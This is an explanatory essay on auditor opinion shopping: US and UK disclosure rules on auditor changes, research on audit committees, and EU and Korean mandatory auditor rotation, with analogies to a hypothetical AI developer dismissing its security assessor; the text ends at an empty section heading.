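When an American public company loses or replaces its financial auditor, it must tell investors and disclose whether the two had disagreed. A company can still dismiss an auditor who is about to give it an unfavorable opinion, but investors who learn of the dispute may sell their shares.

### How the rules began

By 1974 companies were already reporting auditor changes to the SEC on Form 8-K, which they file when something important happens between their regular reports. That year the SEC's chief accountant, John "Sandy" Burton, proposed broader disclosure. Seamons (1974) explained in an internal SEC memo, *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, that Burton wanted to give auditors more leverage over management. The SEC's corporate finance staff were uneasy about using disclosure to change how companies and auditors dealt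 with each other.

Burton's boldest proposal covered companies that changed auditors after an accounting dispute. Suppose a company wants to book a $4 million fee as this year's revenue, its auditor objects, and it hires another who agrees. If the company later booked similar fees, it would have to show in a footnote to its accounts how they would appear under the old auditor's method, so investors could see what it had gained by switching. Burton expected the rule to apply rarely because it would discourage such switches. A version of the rule remains in Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for disclosures outside the financial statements.

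Burton also wanted companies to disclose how they chose their auditors. According to Seamons, Burton admitted that many had made the choice on the golf course or over dinner. The SEC adopted new disclosure rules that December.

Worries about shopping revived in the 1980s. According to an SEC speech in December 1985, 523 public companies had changed auditors the year before. Earlier in 1985, the SEC had asked for public comments on opinion shopping, partly because, as Rietberg notes, it feared that companies and auditors were defining "disagreement" too narrowly. The SEC (1988) wrote in its annual report that it had strengthened the rules on auditor changes and possible shopping, and had then shortened the deadline for reporting a change of auditor.

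A company could also fail to report a change. In *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, Coulson (1988), then the SEC's chief accountant, describes asking the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, to make departing auditors tell the SEC when a company had not reported the change. Chenok (1988) replied for the AICPA that it had asked its section for firms with SEC clients to consider a notification rule. Coulson wanted the rule to cover every auditor, because more than half of the firms that practiced before the SEC did not belong to the section.

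The section did eventually require notification, which Lennox says lets the SEC identify companies that have not filed. In 1988 the section's members audited 87 percent of public companies, which earned 99 percent of all public companies' revenue, so the companies outside the rule were mostly small.

### What a company must disclose today

Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a company has four business days to report that its auditor has left. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* requires the company to specify whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reelection or was discharged. The law firm Cooley's checklist, *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, warns companies against vaguer phrases such as "parted ways". The distinction matters because a company shopping for an opinion dismisses its auditor, while a resignation is the auditor's decision.

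Item 304 also requires the company to disclose any modified opinion from the last two years, including a going-concern opinion, and whether the board or its audit committee recommended or approved the change of auditor. Investors already know about a modified opinion, since the company published it at the time, but they are less likely to know about disagreements with the former auditor.

A disagreement counts if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the company not satisfied the auditor. It can concern the accounting, the disclosures or the scope of the audit. The SEC manual requires companies to report even disagreements that they settled to the auditor's satisfaction, although Cooley describes disagreements as "unresolved" differences. Without this requirement, a company could accept its auditor's position in March, dismiss the auditor in April and report no disagreement.

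The company must also disclose four kinds of warning from the auditor, which the rules call reportable events. Thomson Reuters' *Down for the Account* (2015), a guide for companies that are changing auditors, lists them:

- The company lacks adequate internal controls.
- The auditor cannot rely on what managers say, or does not want its name associated with their financial statements.
- The auditor needs to expand the audit significantly.
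- The auditor has learned something that casts serious doubt on earlier accounts or audit reports.

A spoken warning is enough to require disclosure. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by asking its auditor to put nothing in writing.

When the company hires a new auditor, it must disclose certain earlier conversations with it, going back two financial years. These include advice on how to account for a particular transaction, advice on what opinion the company might receive, and any discussion of a matter on which the old auditor disagreed with the company. The company must describe the issue and the new auditor's view, and say whether it also consulted the old auditor.

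This part of Item 304 comes closest to describing opinion shopping, but it covers only the firm the company hires. Broadview Financial, the savings and loan company that approached four large audit firms about its $4 million fee, would have had to disclose its discussions with the firm it hired, but not with the firms that turned it down. Investors would have learned that Broadview had sought another view, but not how many firms had disagreed with it.

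The rules don't generally require a company to say why it changed auditors, and Thomson Reuters says companies often leave the reason out. Companies gave no reason for four in five of the dismissals that Lennox studied.

### The former auditor's letter

A company has a reason to play down a dispute with its former auditor. It must therefore show the auditor its disclosure and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. The company publishes the letter with its filing. If the auditor won't write one, the SEC (2008) requires the company to disclose that too.

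The auditor's letter makes it risky for a company to lie about a disagreement, but the auditor responds only to what the company has written. If the company gives no reason for the change, the auditor can truthfully agree with every statement in the filing while believing it lost the job for being strict. Companies also typically send the auditor a draft and settle any objections before they file. This probably makes the filings more accurate, but it means readers rarely see an open argument.

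Auditors may avoid writing a hostile letter for fear of losing business. Cowle and Rowe found that audit offices lost business after giving clients adverse opinions on their internal controls, and a firm known for hostile letters might lose business too.

### Super Micro and EY

Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, had a public dispute in 2024 with EY, the Big 4 firm that was auditing it for the first time. In July, EY told the company's audit committee that it was concerned about governance and about whether it was receiving complete information. The board appointed a special committee to investigate. EY resigned on October 24, before the investigation or the audit was finished.

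Super Micro filed its Form 8-K on October 30, the last day allowed. The filing quoted EY as saying it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it, because of information it had recently received. EY also said it did not want to be associated with the financial statements managers had prepared. Both reasons closely match the second reportable event in Item 304. In the same filing, Super Micro said it disagreed with EY's decision and did not expect to have to restate its accounts. Its shares fell by about a third that day.

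In December the special committee reported that it had found no misconduct by managers and that the facts it examined did not support EY's conclusions. In February 2025 the new auditor, BDO, gave the accounts a clean opinion but the company's internal controls an adverse one.

Super Micro was not shopping when it lost EY, because EY chose to leave. But without the filing, an investor reading BDO's clean opinion on the accounts might never have known that another large firm had refused to continue. The filing did not reveal what information had alarmed EY, but its general statement that EY no longer trusted the company's representations was enough to move the share price.

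### Asking another firm for its opinion

The disclosure rules apply only once a company changes auditors. A separate professional standard applies earlier, when the company asks another firm what that firm would conclude. The AICPA introduced it in 1986 as SAS 50, and a later version is now the PCAOB's *AS 6105*.

Suppose a company disagrees with its auditor about when to record revenue from a large contract and asks a second firm for a written view. The second firm should ask the company to let it speak to the incumbent auditor and to let the incumbent answer fully. It can then find out whether the incumbent has reached a different conclusion, whether managers dispute that conclusion, and how they have treated similar contracts. The same rules cover spoken advice if the firm concludes that someone involved in the transaction will use the advice as an important factor in deciding how to account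 for the transaction.

A company might try to avoid the call by describing its contract as hypothetical. Under the PCAOB standard, accountants should not write reports on hypothetical transactions, because they could not know whether an incumbent auditor had already taken a different view of the same facts.

The call should make shopping harder because the second firm hears the other side of the argument and the incumbent learns that its client is looking elsewhere. But the second firm can still disagree with the incumbent. The standard also doesn't specify what the second firm should do if the company refuses permission, although a refusal should make the firm suspicious.

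It is also hard to police an informal conversation in which a partner hints at how flexible the firm might be. And firms may ignore the standard, as the new auditors in the 1984 savings and loan case ignored a similar one.

### Britain lets the auditor speak first

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer to send the company a statement of its reasons whenever it leaves. The auditor must also describe anything connected with its departure that it thinks shareholders or creditors should know. Auditors of other companies can skip the statement if they are leaving for certain routine reasons and have nothing of that kind to report.

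The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, or to ask a court for permission to withhold it. The court can give permission if it finds that the auditor is using the statement to get needless publicity for defamatory claims. Unless the court gives permission, the auditor also files the statement with Companies House, the public register of companies.

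| | United States | Britain (listed companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the main account | The company | The departing auditor |
| Is a reason required? | Generally not | Yes |
| Must it list past disagreements? | Yes, if serious enough | Only if the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know |
| Must it disclose earlier talks with the new auditor? | Yes | No |
| How the other side can respond | The auditor writes a letter | The company can go to court |

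The British approach prevents a company from staying silent about why its auditor left, but relies on the auditor to be frank. An auditor can attribute its departure to a competitive tender without explaining why the company held one. The American rules require answers to more specific questions, which are harder to evade without lying. A rule could require the auditor both to give its reasons and to answer the American questions.

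### Have the rules reduced shopping?

Disclosure can deter a company only if investors react to it. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell significantly when companies disclosed disagreements with their former auditors. Managers who own shares or stock options therefore lose money when they replace an auditor after a dispute.

Even a small fall in the share price might be enough to deter a switch. Fernhill, the invented company with a modified opinion last year, could cut its chance of another from 78 to 54 percent by switching auditors. If a modified opinion would lower its share price by 10 percent, switching would save shareholders an expected 2.4 percent. If news of a disagreement lowered the price by 3 percent, they would lose more than they saved. But a manager who expects to lose their job over a modified opinion may still think the switch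 worthwhile.

Disclosure should also help an auditor who stays. A company's threat to dismiss its auditor is less convincing if both know that the company would have to report their disagreement and that the auditor could dispute the company's account. This was the leverage Burton had wanted in 1974. Statistics on auditor changes would not capture this effect, because the company and its auditor would settle the disagreement without a change.

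Disclosure rules have not ended shopping, since Lennox found it in the United States while they were in force. Some companies may have had little to disclose. The dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping came late, but usually before the financial year ended, and so before the auditor would have written its opinion. A company that expects an objection can dismiss its auditor before the auditor formally raises one, and then truthfully report no disagreement.

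Other companies seem to have switched auditors despite having to disclose a disagreement. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao found that accounting changes that raised profit were especially common after switches where the company had reported a disagreement. A reported disagreement was therefore a useful warning to investors about the accounts that followed.

It is much harder to tell whether the rules reduced shopping. Lennox found shopping both in Britain and in the United States, where the rules were stricter, but the two studies covered different years and don't show which country had more of it. The American estimate also counts only companies that dismissed their auditors, so any company that the rules deterred from doing so would appear in the data as an ordinary client that kept its auditor. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a change in the rules, accounting for anything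 else that changed at the time.

Office switches provide indirect evidence. A company that moves to another office of the same audit firm does not have to file a Form 8-K. If companies switch offices to avoid disclosure, they must see disclosure as a drawback. But the requirement may also push some of them into less visible forms of shopping instead of stopping them.

The rules probably deter some companies, mainly those whose dispute with the auditor has become serious enough to report. They are less of a deterrent to companies that change auditors before a dispute gets that far, and they do nothing to stop those that get their way by threatening to leave. They more certainly help investors, by giving them information that the new auditor's opinion would not contain.

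### What could accompany a confidential security audit

Most of what an American company must disclose about a change of auditor concerns the relationship between the two, which a developer could describe without revealing how its security works. Larkspur, the AI developer that dismissed its assessor after reading a critical draft, could have disclosed the following:

| Disclosure | What Larkspur would publish | Could it reveal security secrets? |
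|---|---|---|
| How the engagement ended | Larkspur dismissed its assessor in May | No |
| Earlier conclusions | The assessor had not issued a letter | No |
| Disagreements | They disagreed about who could copy model weights | Yes, if too specific |
| Earlier talks with the new assessor | They had discussed the disputed matter before Larkspur hired it | Yes, if too specific |
| Approval | Whether Larkspur's board approved the change | No |
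| The former assessor's letter | Whether it agrees with this account | No, if equally general |

Only the descriptions of the dispute need much care. It would be unwise to publish that eleven engineers could copy the weights from a particular research cluster. A thief would learn very little from "a disagreement about access to model weights", but the customer would know to ask questions before relying on the new letter. A general statement can be informative, as Super Micro's filing showed. Larkspur could give the details to a regulator, or to the customer under a nondisclosure agreement.

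Under a four-day disclosure deadline, the customer would have heard about the May dismissal weeks before the new assessor signed its letter on June 28. It could also have distinguished this case from the one in which Larkspur's assessor stepped down after merging with a supplier. In that case, the disclosure would show a resignation and no disagreement, and the former assessor could confirm it. Stating the reason for the change, as in Britain, would make the difference clearer.

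Under rules copied from the American ones, Larkspur would not have to mention the other firm it consulted, which would have insisted on the same fix as the first assessor. A rule for security audits could require a developer to list every firm it consulted about a disputed finding, including those it did not hire. Those firms would need a way to correct the list, since a developer could leave one out.

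The other gap concerns scope. Larkspur's new assessor agreed to leave out the research cluster, so it and Larkspur had no disagreement to report. Larkspur could still disclose that its first assessment covered research systems and its second did not, without naming any system or describing its defenses.

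## Does it help to put the audit committee in charge of hiring and firing?

Disclosure rules let managers replace a strict auditor as long as they report it. A more direct remedy is to take the choice away from them, since an audit checks their own work. In the United States, the directors on the audit committee hire and fire the auditor. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the release that introduced the current rule, explains that managers may be under pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, especially if their pay depends on the share price. Directors with no other ties to the company should find it easier to judge its accounts objectively.

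The SEC had encouraged audit committees since 1940, and stock exchanges began to require them in the 1970s. But until 2002, some committees took an active part in replacing an auditor, while others left the decision to the full board.

### What committees did before 2002

Lennox also examined what audit committees did about auditor dismissals in the study that attributed 17 percent of them to shopping. Companies had to report any committee approval in their Form 8-K filings, and Lennox searched these for the words "approved" and "recommended". Of the 828 companies that dismissed an auditor between 1996 and 1998, 684 definitely had an audit committee.

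| Type of dismissal | Committee approved | No approval reported | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like shopping | 37 | 61 | 38% |
| Other | 379 | 207 | 65% |

Committees were therefore much less likely to approve the dismissals that looked like shopping. But most filings that reported no committee approval either named no approver or listed the full board. In those cases, the committee may have opposed the dismissal, or it may have taken no part in the decision, perhaps to avoid a conflict with managers.

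To separate the two explanations, Lennox counted committee meetings at the 517 companies that disclosed them. Committees held an average of 0.45 more meetings in the year of a dismissal than in a comparison year, presumably because some met to discuss it. The increase was 0.55 meetings where the committee approved the dismissal and 0.26 where it did not. So some of the committees that did not approve had probably taken no part, but others seem to have met about the dismissal and withheld their approval. Lennox found no sign that committees met less often at companies that were shopping, as they should have if those companies had bypassed them.

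Lennox then modeled the two steps separately. The first equation predicts whether a committee took part, and the second whether it approved if it did:

> chance of taking part = Φ(j + k × expected meetings)

> chance of approval = Φ(0.58 − 2.28 × [P(old) − P(new)])

The term in square brackets is how much a switch would lower the chance of a modified opinion, as in the counterfactual opinion test. If the two auditors were equally likely to give a modified opinion, a committee that took part had a 72 percent chance of approving a dismissal. Fernhill, the invented company, could cut its chance of a second modified opinion by 24 percentage points by switching, so its committee would have a 51 percent chance of approving.

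Lennox estimated expected meetings from company size alone, so the model assumes that nothing else affects whether a committee takes part. If boards tend to take over the choice of auditor when a company is in trouble, the model will misclassify this as disapproval by the committee. The meeting counts are some evidence against this, but a troubled company's committee has many other reasons to meet.

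### Why independent members left

The average committee also lost members, with 0.67 of its 2.84 pre-dismissal members leaving during the year. Independent members left more often when the model predicted that the committee had disapproved. The link was weaker for members with job, family or business ties to the company, and could have been due to chance. Directors who did not sit on the audit committee were no more likely to leave, so the departures were probably not part of a general pattern of directors leaving failing companies.

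Lennox offers two explanations. Managers may have removed the members who objected, to get more control over the choice of auditor. Or the members may have resigned because they did not want their names associated with the dismissal. They had legal reasons to leave, since American courts expect more care from audit committee members than from other outside directors. Companies did not disclose which members had resigned and which had been removed. They also did not say when members left, so some may have left before the auditor did.

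Under both explanations, the committee would be less able to protect the next auditor that displeases managers, but the remedies differ. Fixed terms would protect members whom managers want to remove. If members are resigning in protest, it would be more useful to require them to explain why publicly, as a departing auditor must in Britain.

*Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, a review of Lennox's research, calls the findings "deeply disturbing". It reports an estimate that 85 percent of committees took part in dismissal decisions, which would be about 581 of the 684. Since 416 committees approved, about 165 companies apparently dismissed their auditor against the committee's wishes.

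This doesn't show that committees usually fail, because companies file a form when they dismiss an auditor but not when a committee talks managers out of it. Suppose managers propose 100 dismissals to get a better opinion, and committees stop 80 of them. A researcher reading the filings would find 20 failures and no successes. Lennox acknowledges that the data could not show when a committee had saved the auditor's job.

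### Which committees protect the auditor

A study can include those successes if it starts with companies that had reason to dismiss their auditor and then looks at which ones did. *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) does this for going-concern opinions that the six largest audit firms gave between 1988 and 1999. A company that has just received its first such warning has an obvious motive to look for another auditor.

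Auditors were more likely to keep their jobs when the committee had more independent members, when its members knew more about corporate governance, and when they owned less of the company's stock. Companies whose committees had more members with ties to management were more successful at opinion shopping.

The result about stock is the least expected, because companies often encourage directors to own shares so that they care about shareholders' interests. But a going-concern opinion can lower the share price, so a committee member with a large holding has some of the same reasons as managers to want a more lenient auditor.

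These findings do not prove that independent committees made auditors safer. In the 1990s companies had more freedom over who sat on their committees, and managers who intended to pressure their auditors had little reason to want independent members. Managers who would have tolerated a critical opinion anyway may have been more willing to accept a strong committee. Lennox raises the same problem with earlier research linking audit committees to more reliable accounts, and notes that this research had mixed results. A 1994 study found that voluntarily formed committees seldom met, and concluded that many existed for appearances.

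### What the law changed

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to make strong audit committees a condition of listing on an American stock exchange. The SEC did so in 2003 with Rule 10A-3. The rule's current text is in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), under *Listing standards relating to audit committees*.

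The rule makes the committee "directly responsible" for appointing the auditor, setting its pay, deciding whether to keep it and overseeing its work. The committee must also resolve disagreements between managers and the auditor about financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee, and the company must provide whatever money the committee decides the audit needs, so managers cannot, at least formally, withhold funds from a strict auditor.

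Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director. Members may not take consulting, advisory or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, or be affiliated with it, for example as an executive. The ban on fees also covers payments to a member's spouse or to a law firm in which the member is a partner. Newly listed companies have up to a year to replace the last members who do not qualify. The rule applies only to listed companies, so a privately held company can still let its managers choose the auditor.

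Typically, the committee invites proposals from several audit firms, interviews the candidates and picks one. Managers usually help organize this and also meet the candidates. Many companies then ask shareholders to ratify the choice. The rule allows such votes, but any recommendation to shareholders must come from the committee.

A dismissed auditor may stay to finish the current year's audit, according to *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise. In that case, the company announces the dismissal in a filing immediately and amends that filing when the auditor has finished.

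A committee that suspects shopping could insist that the old auditor still write that year's opinion, so managers would gain nothing that year by switching. The old auditor would also have no future fees from the client to protect, and in DeAngelo's theory those fees are the main reason to give in. Lennox found that shoppers tended to switch late and suggested banning late changes of auditor.

### How managers keep their influence

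The law did not end opinion shopping. Choi et al. and Newton et al. both found signs of it in later data, and most of the companies they studied should have had audit committees that met the new standard.

Part of the reason seems to be that company managers still had a say. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed audit partners and audit managers for a study published in 2010. The auditors thought committees had become more active and powerful since the law, but many said that company management still drove decisions to hire or fire auditors. They were well placed to know because they had to win the work, but interviews with auditors cannot show how often management overrode a committee that disagreed.

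In 2015 Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler studied executives who had once worked for audit firms. They found that these ties still influenced which firm a company hired, and that auditors chosen under management's influence were less independent afterward. An executive might recommend a former employer simply because its work is familiar, which would be harmless, but that doesn't explain the later loss of independence as easily.

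Managers can get the auditor they want without defying the committee. The committee meets a few times a year, while managers deal with the auditor constantly and supply most of what the committee hears about it. Suppose Fernhill's finance chief truthfully tells the committee that the auditor is slow and that a rival would charge 20 percent less. If nobody mentions that the auditor is likely to give a going-concern opinion, the committee may approve the change in good faith.

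The rule also covers the choice of audit firm but has no provision on who within the firm runs the audit. The committee may never hear about a client's request to take someone off the audit, like the one Mauro Botta alleged at PwC.

A more recent study, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, tested for the protective effect that researchers had found before the law. It found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and the dismissal of auditors after going-concern opinions. Neither expertise nor the committee's other characteristics predicted whether a company received such an opinion.

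One possible reason is that committees became more alike. Once every listed company must have an independent committee, researchers have few weak committees to compare with strong ones, so they could miss the benefit even if the rule has made all auditors safer. Many companies may also have met the formal requirements without changing who actually decides. The study does not show which explanation is right, and dismissals after a going-concern opinion may be too rare to reveal a modest effect.

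### What a committee needs to be able to stop shopping

The most basic requirement is that committee members do not depend on managers, which legal tests check only partly. A member who receives no fee may still be a close friend of the chief executive. Enron's filings, according to Lennox, did not disclose its contributions to organizations affiliated with two members of its audit committee. The SEC acknowledged that its two tests would not catch every business relationship and left stock exchanges to add their own tests.

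Members also need to understand what the auditor is objecting to. Rule 10A-3 does not require any expertise, but exchanges have added their own requirements. Journal of Accountancy reported that in 2002 the New York Stock Exchange proposed requiring every member to be financially literate and at least one to have expertise in accounting or financial management. A committee overseeing a security assessment would need someone who could tell whether a dispute about access to a research cluster was serious or a technicality.

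Neither quality helps much if the company can dismiss the auditor anyway, as many companies apparently did in the 1990s. The committee needs the power to block a dismissal and enough information to know when to use it. Before approving a change, it could meet the auditor without managers present and ask what opinion the auditor expected to give and what the auditor and the managers disagreed about. If Larkspur, the AI developer, had needed such a committee's approval to dismiss its first assessor, the directors would have heard about the eleven engineers who could copy its model weights.

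An audit committee might still have let the assessor go, because it works for shareholders. In financial audit, shareholders are among the main readers of the opinion, and they are likely to lose money if the accounts are false. But the harm from a stolen AI model could fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer.

Suppose fixing Larkspur's cluster would cost $30 million and reduce the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost shareholders $200 million and do $2 billion of harm to everyone else. The fix would save shareholders an expected $20 million, which is less than it costs, but it would spare everyone else an expected $200 million of harm. Even an independent, expert and powerful committee would turn it down if it cared only about shareholders.

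Such a committee would still want to know how secure the company was, so it might welcome a strict confidential report. But it would have little reason to want an equally strict public letter if the letter could lose the company a large contract. Some AI developers' boards also have a legal duty to the public, and their directors might choose differently.

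## Does mandatory rotation prevent shopping or give it cover?

An independent audit committee can stop managers from dismissing a strict auditor, but it may also keep a lenient one for decades. *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024), an article from TXCPA, the Texas society of accountants, cites 18 companies that have had the same auditor for at least 100 years. Mandatory rotation limits how long one audit firm may serve a client, so a company can't keep a lenient auditor indefinitely. However, the company must then replace its auditor on a known date and may look for a lenient one.

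### What European law requires

In 2014 the European Union adopted Regulation 537/2014, most of which took effect in June 2016. It covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. One firm may audit such a company for at most ten years. After that, neither the firm nor any member of its network in the EU may audit the company for four years. According to CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), guidance from the EU's audit regulators, the limit addresses the "familiarity threat", the risk that an auditor comes to trust a client too much.

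Member states can set a shorter limit or allow a longer one. They may let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it holds a public tender after the first ten, or for up to 24 if it then appoints a second firm to audit jointly with the first. Either extension needs the audit committee's recommendation and the shareholders' approval. In exceptional cases the regulator can add two more years. The partners in charge must leave the audit after seven years and stay off it for three, even if their firm remains.

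The regulation also controls how a company picks its next auditor. The audit committee must offer at least two candidates and give reasons for preferring one. The company has to judge the bids by criteria it set in advance, consider what regulators found when they inspected the bidders, and be able to prove to the regulator that the process was fair. It may not design the tender to exclude smaller audit firms. If the board rejects the committee's choice, it must tell shareholders why and propose another firm that took part in the tender. These rules make it harder for a company to appoint an auditor it has already chosen, although the committee could still include a second candidate it has no intention of recommending.

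The EU's Audit Directive, a companion law, deals with opinion shopping more directly. A company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement about accounting. Under this rule, the American savings and loan companies that replaced their auditors in a dispute over mortgage securities could not lawfully have done so for that reason. The regulator also receives an explanation of any dismissal or resignation. When one audit firm replaces another, the old firm must show the new one its confidential reports to the audit committee.

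This protection lasts only as long as the auditor's term, which can be as short as one year under the regulation. A company that appoints its auditor annually can wait a few months and decline to renew, though it then has to hold a tender. Auditors in Belgium have three-year terms. Italy has limited audit firms to nine years since 1975, and under a 2006 reform a company appoints its auditor for the full nine years. Germany, Denmark and Sweden had no rotation rule for audit firms until the EU imposed one.

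### The case on each side

Rotation limits the future profit, or quasi-rent, that an auditor can lose by refusing to give a client the opinion it wants. Suppose a client pays $50,000 a year more than its audit costs. Under a ten-year limit, an auditor in its second year could lose $400,000. In the ninth year it could lose $50,000, and in the tenth it has nothing left to lose. The limit therefore reduces the pressure on an auditor most near the end of its time with a client, and much less at the beginning.

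Supporters also expect a new firm to notice what the old one had stopped questioning. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) describes their argument that a partner from another firm is freer to criticize earlier judgments than a colleague of the person who made them. Supporters also argue that an auditor has a reason to be careful if it knows a rival will soon read its work.

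Opponents reply that a new auditor knows too little about the company to spot its errors. It also has less reason to learn, because it can't use most of that knowledge elsewhere. Each change also brings startup costs for both the company and the auditor.

Opponents also object that mandatory rotation could hide shopping. DeFond and Zhang warned in 2014 that a company could pick a more pliable auditor "under the guise of switching to a more independent one". Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies change auditors by choice each year, and ten of those are shopping. An investor who sees a change should put the chance of shopping at 20 percent. A ten-year limit forces about 100 companies to change each year. If the ten shoppers are among them, the chance falls to 10 percent, and none of the shoppers has to explain why it left.

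But a company can use this cover only when its own rotation is due. A company that expects a going-concern opinion in its auditor's fourth year can't wait six more years for the rotation.

### Fees and market concentration

Italy's rule applied to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. Until 2006, companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) uses data on auditors' fees and hours. Departing auditors charged 7 percent more than normal in their last year. New auditors charged 16 percent less than normal in their first year but worked 17 percent more hours, so their hourly rate was about 28 percent below normal. They later charged enough above normal to more than recover the discount.

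This is the low-balling that DeAngelo described and that Barua and colleagues could not find in the United States. Rotation may encourage it by making it easier to predict how long an auditor will keep a client. Most Italian companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, so an audit firm that won a tender could be fairly sure of recovering its discount.

Korea required companies to change audit firms every six years from 2006 to 2010. Kwon, Lim and Simnett, in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, found that audit fees and hours rose under the rule but audit quality did not. Korean regulators cited the extra cost when they proposed to repeal the rule.

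The EU hoped that more frequent tenders would help smaller audit firms compete with the Big 4. Frequent tenders might instead help the Big 4, if large companies leaving one of these firms consider only the other three. Florio found little research on which effect is larger. In Italy, large international firms still audited more than 90 percent of listed companies in the early 2000s, after nearly two decades of rotation. In Korea, audit fees became less concentrated after 2006. KPMG's Korean affiliate built a showroom to demonstrate its audit methods to companies about to change auditors.

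More competition among auditors could help in some ways and hurt in others. Newton and colleagues found that American companies shopped for internal control opinions mainly where auditors competed hard for clients.

### Audit quality

Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that Italian companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a rotation than later in the auditor's tenure. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied Italian companies from 1985 to 2004 in a working paper, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, and found that auditors were most cautious in their third and last three-year term. They also report that 58 percent of the regulator's disciplinary measures against audit partners concerned auditors in their first term. If auditors were equally likely to be at fault in every year, the share would have been a little over a third.

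These results have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for rotation. Auditors may improve as they get to know the client, in which case rotation removes a good auditor every nine years. Or they may become stricter because they can no longer be reappointed, in which case rotation improves audits. Learning should already improve quality in the second term, while the end of reappointment should improve it only in the third. The rate of disciplinary measures fell from each term to the next, which fits learning better. But the working paper's evidence on accounting shows a change in the last term, when auditors could no longer be reappointed, so both explanations may be partly right.

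*Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella and Florio, 2015) reached a more favorable conclusion from 1,583 annual observations of Italian companies between 1998 and 2011. Audit quality improved after a rotation, but only at companies whose auditor was outside the Big 4. Smaller audit firms may depend more on each client, so limiting what a client can offer them may improve their audits more.

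Even if a fresh reviewer helps, they need not come from another firm. Horton and colleagues studied Italian companies from 2006 to 2012, when the law required both partners and firms to rotate. They found no measurable benefit from changing the firm beyond the benefit of changing the partner.

The EU's wider experiment is still hard to judge. Research in the Netherlands in 2020 found weaker audits in the first years after a change of auditor, as in Italy. Extensions and transitional rules have let many other companies keep their auditors. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping*, could not tell how often the EU rule had forced companies in Belgium, France and Portugal to change auditors. Montenegro, Meira and Silva (2023), in *The investors’ prospects on mandatory auditor rotation*, a study of listed Portuguese companies, described the rule's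 costs and benefits as "far from being conclusive".

The newest reviews disagree somewhat. Florio examined 128 studies of firm and partner rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Favorable and unfavorable findings were about equally common until 2015, and favorable ones have been slightly more common since. Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, conclude that forcing companies to change audit firms has had limited or negative effects on quality, and that changing partners may be a better compromise. Their conclusion deserves more weight on this question because it rests on research into legally required changes. In many of the studies Florio counted, researchers inferred the effects of rotation from how long auditors had served, or surveyed people's opinions of it. Still, Cameran and Pettinicchio wrote some of the critical Italian research, just as Florio helped write the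 favorable study.

### Does rotation change how much companies shop?

Few researchers have measured shopping under a rotation rule. The best evidence comes from Korea, which introduced two opposite rules at different times. The first, which researchers call mandatory retention, required companies to keep an auditor for at least three years. It applied to companies on the main stock exchange from 1997 and to those on the exchange for smaller companies from 2002. In 2006, Korea added the six-year limit on keeping the same auditor.

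Lee and colleagues applied a version of Lennox's counterfactual opinion test to 12,867 annual observations from 2000 to 2009. They estimated that the retention rule made a company about 14 percentage points less likely to be shopping, and that adding the rotation rule canceled that reduction. The first result is plausible because a minimum term makes it harder to threaten an auditor with dismissal.

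The second result is doubtful because the test counts a company as a shopper if it made the favorable choice, even when the law required that choice. A company that received a modified opinion just before its six years ran out could therefore count as a shopper even though it had to change auditors. Lee and colleagues also did a separate analysis of the decisions that companies were free to make, which left 4,341 observations. Once they allowed for other year-to-year changes, neither rule had a detectable effect.

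*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) tests the idea of cover more directly. It examines 494 compulsory changes of auditor in Korea and, using data on companies that were free to choose, estimates that 180 of the companies forced to change would have wanted to anyway. If rotation hid successful shopping, these 180 should have received better opinions than the 314 that would have preferred to keep their auditor. Their opinions were no better after the study allowed for their finances and earlier opinions, and their accounts were no more flattering. A sample this small could miss a modest effect.

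The same study did find signs of leniency where the retention rule kept companies with an auditor they already preferred. These companies received fewer modified opinions than companies that would rather have left, and they were more likely to keep the auditor once they could choose. The rule could still reduce shopping overall, because a minimum term protects strict auditors as well as lenient ones.

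Kim, Lee and Lee (2015), in a Korean study also titled *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors appointed through mandatory rotation were more likely in their first year to give a distressed client its first going-concern opinion than auditors hired after a voluntary change. This suggests that mandatory changes involve less shopping than voluntary ones, but it does not show that rotation reduced shopping, because the old auditors might have been just as strict had they stayed.

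Fixed terms seem to affect when companies switch auditors. In Belgium, companies that received a going-concern opinion in the last year of a three-year term were four times as likely to switch auditors at the end of the term as those that received one earlier. The term protected the auditor from being replaced over an unfavorable opinion, but only until the term ended.

The evidence that mandatory rotation prevents opinion shopping is weak, and so is the evidence that it gives shoppers useful cover. The case for protecting auditors from dismissal during a fixed term is somewhat stronger.

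### Why the United States did not follow

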